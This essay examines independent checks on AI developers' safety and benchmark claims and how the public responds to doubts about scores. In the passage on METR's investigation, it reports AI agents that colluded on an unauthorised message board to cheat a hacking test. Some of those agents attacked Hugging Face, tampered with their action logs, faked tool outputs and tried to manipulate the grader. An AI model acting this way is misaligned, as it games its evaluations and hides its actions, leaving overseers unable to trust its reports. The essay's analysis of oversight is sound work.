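| Comparison | Estimates of how the work would go without AI | A randomly chosen group without AI |
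| What it can support | A decision about safeguards now | An estimate of AI's average effect on beginners |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Only with Anthropic's cooperation | Yes, with different models and a laboratory |

The trial raises doubts about some of Anthropic's evidence. Most participants in Anthropic's exercise said they could not have finished in time without the model, but people may be poor judges of that. In the trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. However, the trial can't show that Mythos 5.2 is safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as an estimate of the worst case.

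Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, and Mythos 5.2 was out by November 10. A company that has to decide about safeguards within weeks can't wait for an eight-week trial and six months of analysis. But it could run such trials regularly to check whether its faster tests predict the trial results.

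### Rivals and institutes as testers

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. The tests covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Anthropic switched off some outside safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved.

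Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

A rival's praise is more convincing than a developer's own, because the rival has something to gain from finding faults. The exercise also came close to a replication, since each company applied new tests to models that the other had already assessed. But the companies may have been lenient with each other, since either could retaliate and both benefit if the public thinks AI is safe. They also tested only public models. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which it said improved on the models in the exercise (OpenAI, 2025).

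Government institutes don't compete with the companies they test. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and a firm called Frontier Design. But outside testers don't always produce independent evidence. Part of METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 repeated Anthropic's report of how the model performed on the company's own research tasks. Treating the two assessments as separate confirmations would count some of the evidence twice.

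### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The most detailed outside check so far followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

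Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the *Brief independent investigation* of agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. One agent concluded that its task was impossible to solve honestly and set up an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used it to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some tried to tamper with the records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool outputs, although those the investigators found were obvious trial runs.

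The investigation also corrected an earlier account. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood found that the agents sometimes gave this reason, but most often said they wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. This is the clearest recent example of an independent check partly contradicting a developer's safety finding. The correction matters because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent from trying to manipulate the grader.

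In scientific terms, this was a reanalysis of existing records, not a replication. The investigators could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the activity, or test whether it would behave the same way under different conditions. They had to use other AI models to read the transcripts, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. METR disclosed that at least one AI summary made an agent's deception sound more innocent than it was.

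OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. They looked almost entirely at events from July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its account on the same day as the investigators published theirs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand.

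Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about its value. One commenter refused to call it independent because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and then invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill do have a reason to go easy on it, but this report contradicted OpenAI on a central point, which is some evidence that these investigators did not.

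### The dispute over contact with METR

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. He said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

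Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, reports that the researchers feared the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said it does not fire people for raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to "embedding" them in the company. Mowshowitz notes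 in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but that the company's track record shaped their view.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because neither side has published what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have had good reason to act, since a company needs to control who sees its secrets, and it may be reluctant to publish details of a personnel case. But an outside investigation depends on employees who can answer questions without fearing for their jobs. If the rules on what they may share are unclear, cautious employees will share too little. A written agreement between the company and the investigators on what staff can discuss would protect the company's secrets and its employees.

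### Who can require a test?

METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the company's own investigation. This now depends mostly on whether the company agrees, but governments are beginning to change that in different ways.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). The Commission can therefore evaluate a model without an invitation from its provider.

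The American system is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that companies have less choice than this suggests. In June, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

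American officials may see a model earlier than European ones do, which is valuable if the model turns out to be dangerous. But if the public doesn't know what the officials tested or what counted as passing, people can learn little about a model's safety from its release. The European powers to test models are public and enforceable, but officials have to use them before there are any results. Neither arrangement clearly covers prototypes that a company uses only internally, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The American framework is tied to release, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing out of the law's reach.

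### How much secrecy is justified?

The case for secrecy is stronger for safety tests than for capability tests. Publishing dangerous questions or exactly where a safeguard fails can help attackers. Publishing test scenarios can also spoil the test, because later models may learn from them what a safety test looks like and get better at recognising the next one.

The case for access is also stronger for safety results, because mistakes do more harm. An inflated maths score misleads customers, but a mistaken finding that a model is safe could lead a company to release a model that helps people make weapons. The company making that judgement loses money if it delays the release. Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time in tests that few people see, as FrontierMath showed.

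These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most of the information needed to check a safety result isn't dangerous. A developer can state how many experts took part, how it chose them, what result would have changed the verdict and which version of the model it tested, without helping anyone do harm. If some details are dangerous, it can let a few vetted outsiders see everything and publish their opinion. Anthropic took a step toward this in a risk report on an early Mythos model, where it planned to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

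This still leaves the public relying on a few reviewers whom the developer chose. A regulator could choose them instead. Companies could also store old models securely after an incident, as OpenAI has done with its prototype, and let approved investigators rerun them under supervision. That would carry some risk, but nobody can currently find out whether the prototype's behaviour in July was typical.

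## How do users and the public respond to doubts about AI scores?

When an outsider finds that an AI score was inflated or cannot be reproduced, readers have a reason to rely on it less. A simple experiment could test whether they do. Researchers could show people an announcement that a model scored 90% on a test, then randomly divide them into four groups. The first group would hear that an independent laboratory also got 90%, the second that the laboratory got only 75%, and the third that the questions had leaked into the model's training data. The fourth, a control group, would hear nothing more. Everyone would then rate the score, the model and its developer.

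Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how people respond to doubts about AI scores. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who use benchmarks at work, and from experiments in which people read a false accuracy figure, a warning or a certificate for an AI system.

### What people who use benchmarks do with them

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They generally found benchmarks useful for comparing models, but disagreed about what a better score was good for. In research, beating earlier methods was often enough, and one interviewee said a paper that did not beat the benchmark would not get published. People in product and policy usually wanted more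 evidence, such as tests they had written themselves or trials with users.

Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a good result was seldom enough to decide whether to release a product.

This asymmetry makes sense if unsuitable models can also score well. Suppose half of the models a company considers are suitable for a job. Suitable models pass the benchmark 95% of the time, but unsuitable ones pass 60% of the time, because their developers prepared them for the test or some questions leaked. Then:

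chance that a model is suitable, after a pass = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

chance that a model is suitable, after a fail = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11

In this invented example, the company learns little from a pass but a lot from a fail. The rule works badly when faulty grading makes good models fail too. For example, a company that rejected GPT-5.6 Sol because of its uncorrected score on the physics benchmark CritPt would have made a mistake.

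The interviewees mostly complained that benchmarks were irrelevant to their work, not that the scores were dishonest. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. A software developer said that many questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, were irrelevant or wrong. People who consider a benchmark irrelevant can believe a score and still ignore it, so learning that outsiders could not reproduce it might have little effect on them.

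The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because only nineteen people took part and they were recruited through professional contacts and social media. Sixteen were men, and the interviews took place before most of today's agent benchmarks existed. Participants may also have described their habits inaccurately. For example, a manager who says she never relies on public scores may still use them to choose which models to test.

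Benchmark scores have sometimes had a large effect on AI funding. Quanta Magazine reports that the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistical ones in a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark run by a US defence research agency, and that this result helped bring on a long decline in interest and funding. Success on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 helped reverse the decline.

### Does anyone trust benchmarks too much?

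In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) criticise the "disproportionate trust placed in benchmarks". They reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, which they found by starting with well-known critiques and following citations in both directions. They included only works that were mainly about problems with benchmarks.

This is a good way to catalogue what can go wrong, but it does not measure trust. To show that trust is disproportionate, researchers would need to know both how much people rely on benchmarks and how much trust benchmarks deserve. The review has plenty of evidence about how much trust they deserve, but Eriksson and colleagues infer how much people trust them from how prominently companies and governments use them. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.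 This shows that an institution relies on benchmarks, but not how much the officials who read a score believe it. The review also shows that many researchers already distrust benchmarks, since more than half of the critical publications appeared in 2023 or later.

Opinion polls measure attitudes to AI itself, so they don't show how people respond to doubts about AI scores. AP-NORC, an American polling centre, reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of US adults hold that view, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in each.

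These polls measure concern about AI, which people can feel whether or not they believe the scores. They may worry because they believe models are as capable as companies report, or because they think companies exaggerate and will sell products that don't work. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, similarly distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label about a model's performance.

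### When the stated accuracy is wrong

One experiment came close to testing the effect of a false score. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, with help from an AI system that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Some participants heard the true figure, while others heard that the 60% system was 90% accurate or that the 90% system was 60% accurate.

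Exaggerating the weaker system's accuracy had some effect, since people agreed with it more often when told it was 90% accurate. But they agreed more with the stronger system even when told it was only 60% accurate, so they must have noticed some of the difference in quality for themselves.

Participants also trusted the good system too little. When they used the system that was 90% accurate and received an honest description of it, they were right only 65% of the time, although they could have been right about 90% of the time by accepting every answer. Doubts about scores could make this kind of mistake worse.

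Quality is harder to notice when a task requires expertise. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with an AI system's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, some participants read that the system was not robust, meaning that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the system's answer.

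This warning was the only introductory information that reliably affected how closely people's trust in each prediction matched the system's performance. However, the particular set of 15 cases people saw explained much more of the variation than anything they had read beforehand. People did not get better at judging the predictions as they went along, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Participants also found it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy, so a survey question about one of these may also measure the others.

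### Labels that vouch for an AI system

Putting a certification label on an AI system is the closest equivalent to telling people that someone independent has checked its score, although labels usually also cover matters such as privacy and fairness. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels raise trust.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found large effects. In the first two of their three experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to screen applications, and some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation. Among 128 people in the first experiment, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. Among 232 people in the second, the same label raised it by 2.06 points, and a version that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63. The third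 experiment used the longer label with 846 people in the UK, and the gain was about 0.8 points whether the system screened job applicants or recommended music.

The label helped in each of these experiments, but by different amounts. The same simple label had more than twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The third experiment also had an unusual comparison group. Everyone read that some AI systems had earned a label, and the comparison group then read that the system in question had not. The gain of 0.8 points therefore combines the benefit of having a label with the harm of lacking one. That harm seems real, because people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less.

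Scharowski et al. (2023) surveyed 302 people for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* and found that labels raised trust, with a stronger effect when more was at stake. But their 12 interviews suggest that labels can ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about a model's performance, which is what benchmark scores measure.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no gain in trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing some of a €100,000 inheritance through an online bank. The adviser was either a certified human or an AI system, which came with no information about checks, with a certificate from TÜV (a well-known German inspection body), or with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

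| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI with a certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

None of the differences between the three AI versions was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to show that, allowing for chance, the proof could have raised trust by at most about 0.1 standard deviations. People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better (3.30 out of 5, versus 2.95 for the AI with no information), although presumably few of them knew how such a proof works.

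The wording may explain part of the disagreement. The certificate in the German experiment came with a warning that it did not ensure that the system worked correctly, while de Almeida and colleagues' participants read that a panel of experts had found that the system met the criteria for trustworthy AI. The issuer may matter too. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Those participants wanted mathematical verification more than any other kind of seal, even though they understood it least.

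Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness as low, medium or high. Trust in a product, willingness to use it and the price people put on it all rose with its rating. People rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a medium label.

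Readers shouldn't assume that an unpublished score is average if companies choose what to publish. Suppose equal numbers of products deserve a rating of 1, 2 or 3, so the average is 2. If only the makers of the best products display their ratings, the unlabelled ones average 1.5. If the makers of the middling products then display theirs to set them apart from the worst, every unlabelled product is a 1. Similarly, when a launch announcement leaves out a well-known benchmark, readers should lower their estimate of the missing score somewhat, although the developer may have an innocent reason for the omission, such as the cost of the test.

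Labels seem to matter less once people have used a system. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, describes a 2026 experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Beforehand, they trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19). Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, but the certificate also led them to follow the system's correct advice more often.

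Tausch and colleagues also found that investment results affected trust more than certificates did. At the end of the experiment, participants read that five years had passed and that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. They trusted the adviser far more after a gain than after a loss (d = 1.25), even though they also read that the state of the market was partly responsible. This was a poor way to weigh the evidence, because one investment can go well or badly by luck, while a proof covers every possible customer.

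### How far does the comparison with science go?

Nobody seems to have directly compared trust in scientific findings with trust in AI scores, so any comparison is an inference from separate experiments.

Some findings from psychology will probably apply to AI scores. News about one failed study changed people's opinions of that study and its author more than news about a whole field changed their opinion of the field. The large effect of a single adviser's results fits this pattern, though it too was measured by comparing bad news with good. A report that one named model's score was wrong will therefore probably harm that model's reputation more than an article about unreliable benchmarks harms the reputation of AI in general.

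People may also care little whether a check was independent. Whether the original laboratory or another one had run the replication made no meaningful difference to readers of psychology news. Certification labels raised trust in some experiments but not in others, so it is hard to predict how much an "independently verified" mark on a score would help. The mark would probably help most if it came from a tester people already know and trust.

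The effect of bad news also depends on what people expected. Wingen's participants expected most psychology findings to replicate, so a low replication rate could disappoint them. Researchers do not seem to have asked members of the public how often they expect an outsider to get the same AI score as the developer. If people already treat scores as advertising, a failed rerun could raise their opinion of a model. For example, someone who sees a score of 90% but assumes the true score is about 75% should think better of the model after an independent laboratory gets 80%.

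Other findings may not carry over, partly because developers sell what they test. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI developers may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. Scientists also gain from impressive results, but their readers are seldom their customers. People may therefore be quicker to suspect deception behind a wrong AI score than behind a failed replication. It is harder to predict how they would react if a developer admitted an error. Candour helped individual scientists, and a company that loses sales by correcting a score gives even better evidence of honesty, but readers may suspect a public-relations exercise.

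AI scores also go out of date much faster than scientific findings, and a corrected score matters little to buyers once a newer model has replaced the one tested. Epoch AI, for example, published a much lower FrontierMath score for the released version of o3 four months after OpenAI's announcement. A late correction can still affect trust in the developer's next score. In Anvari and Lakens's experiment, people who read only about failed replications did not trust future research significantly less, but it is unknown whether the same is true of trust in a developer's future scores.

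The biggest difference may be that anyone can test a chatbot on a few of their own tasks, while hardly anyone can repeat a psychology study at home. The experiments suggest that people pay close attention to results, so this should limit the harm from a grossly exaggerated score.

Trying a model offers less protection against a moderate exaggeration. If one model succeeds at 90% of a user's tasks and another at 80%, and the user tries each on 15 tasks, there is about a 30% chance that the better model will do no better than the worse one. Users also need to be able to recognise a correct answer, which people without medical training could not do with the skin lesions. Trying a model is even less useful for checking safety, because a dangerous failure that happens once in 600 uses will almost never appear in a short trial. The public therefore depends on other people's tests for safety results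 about as much as it does for scientific findings.
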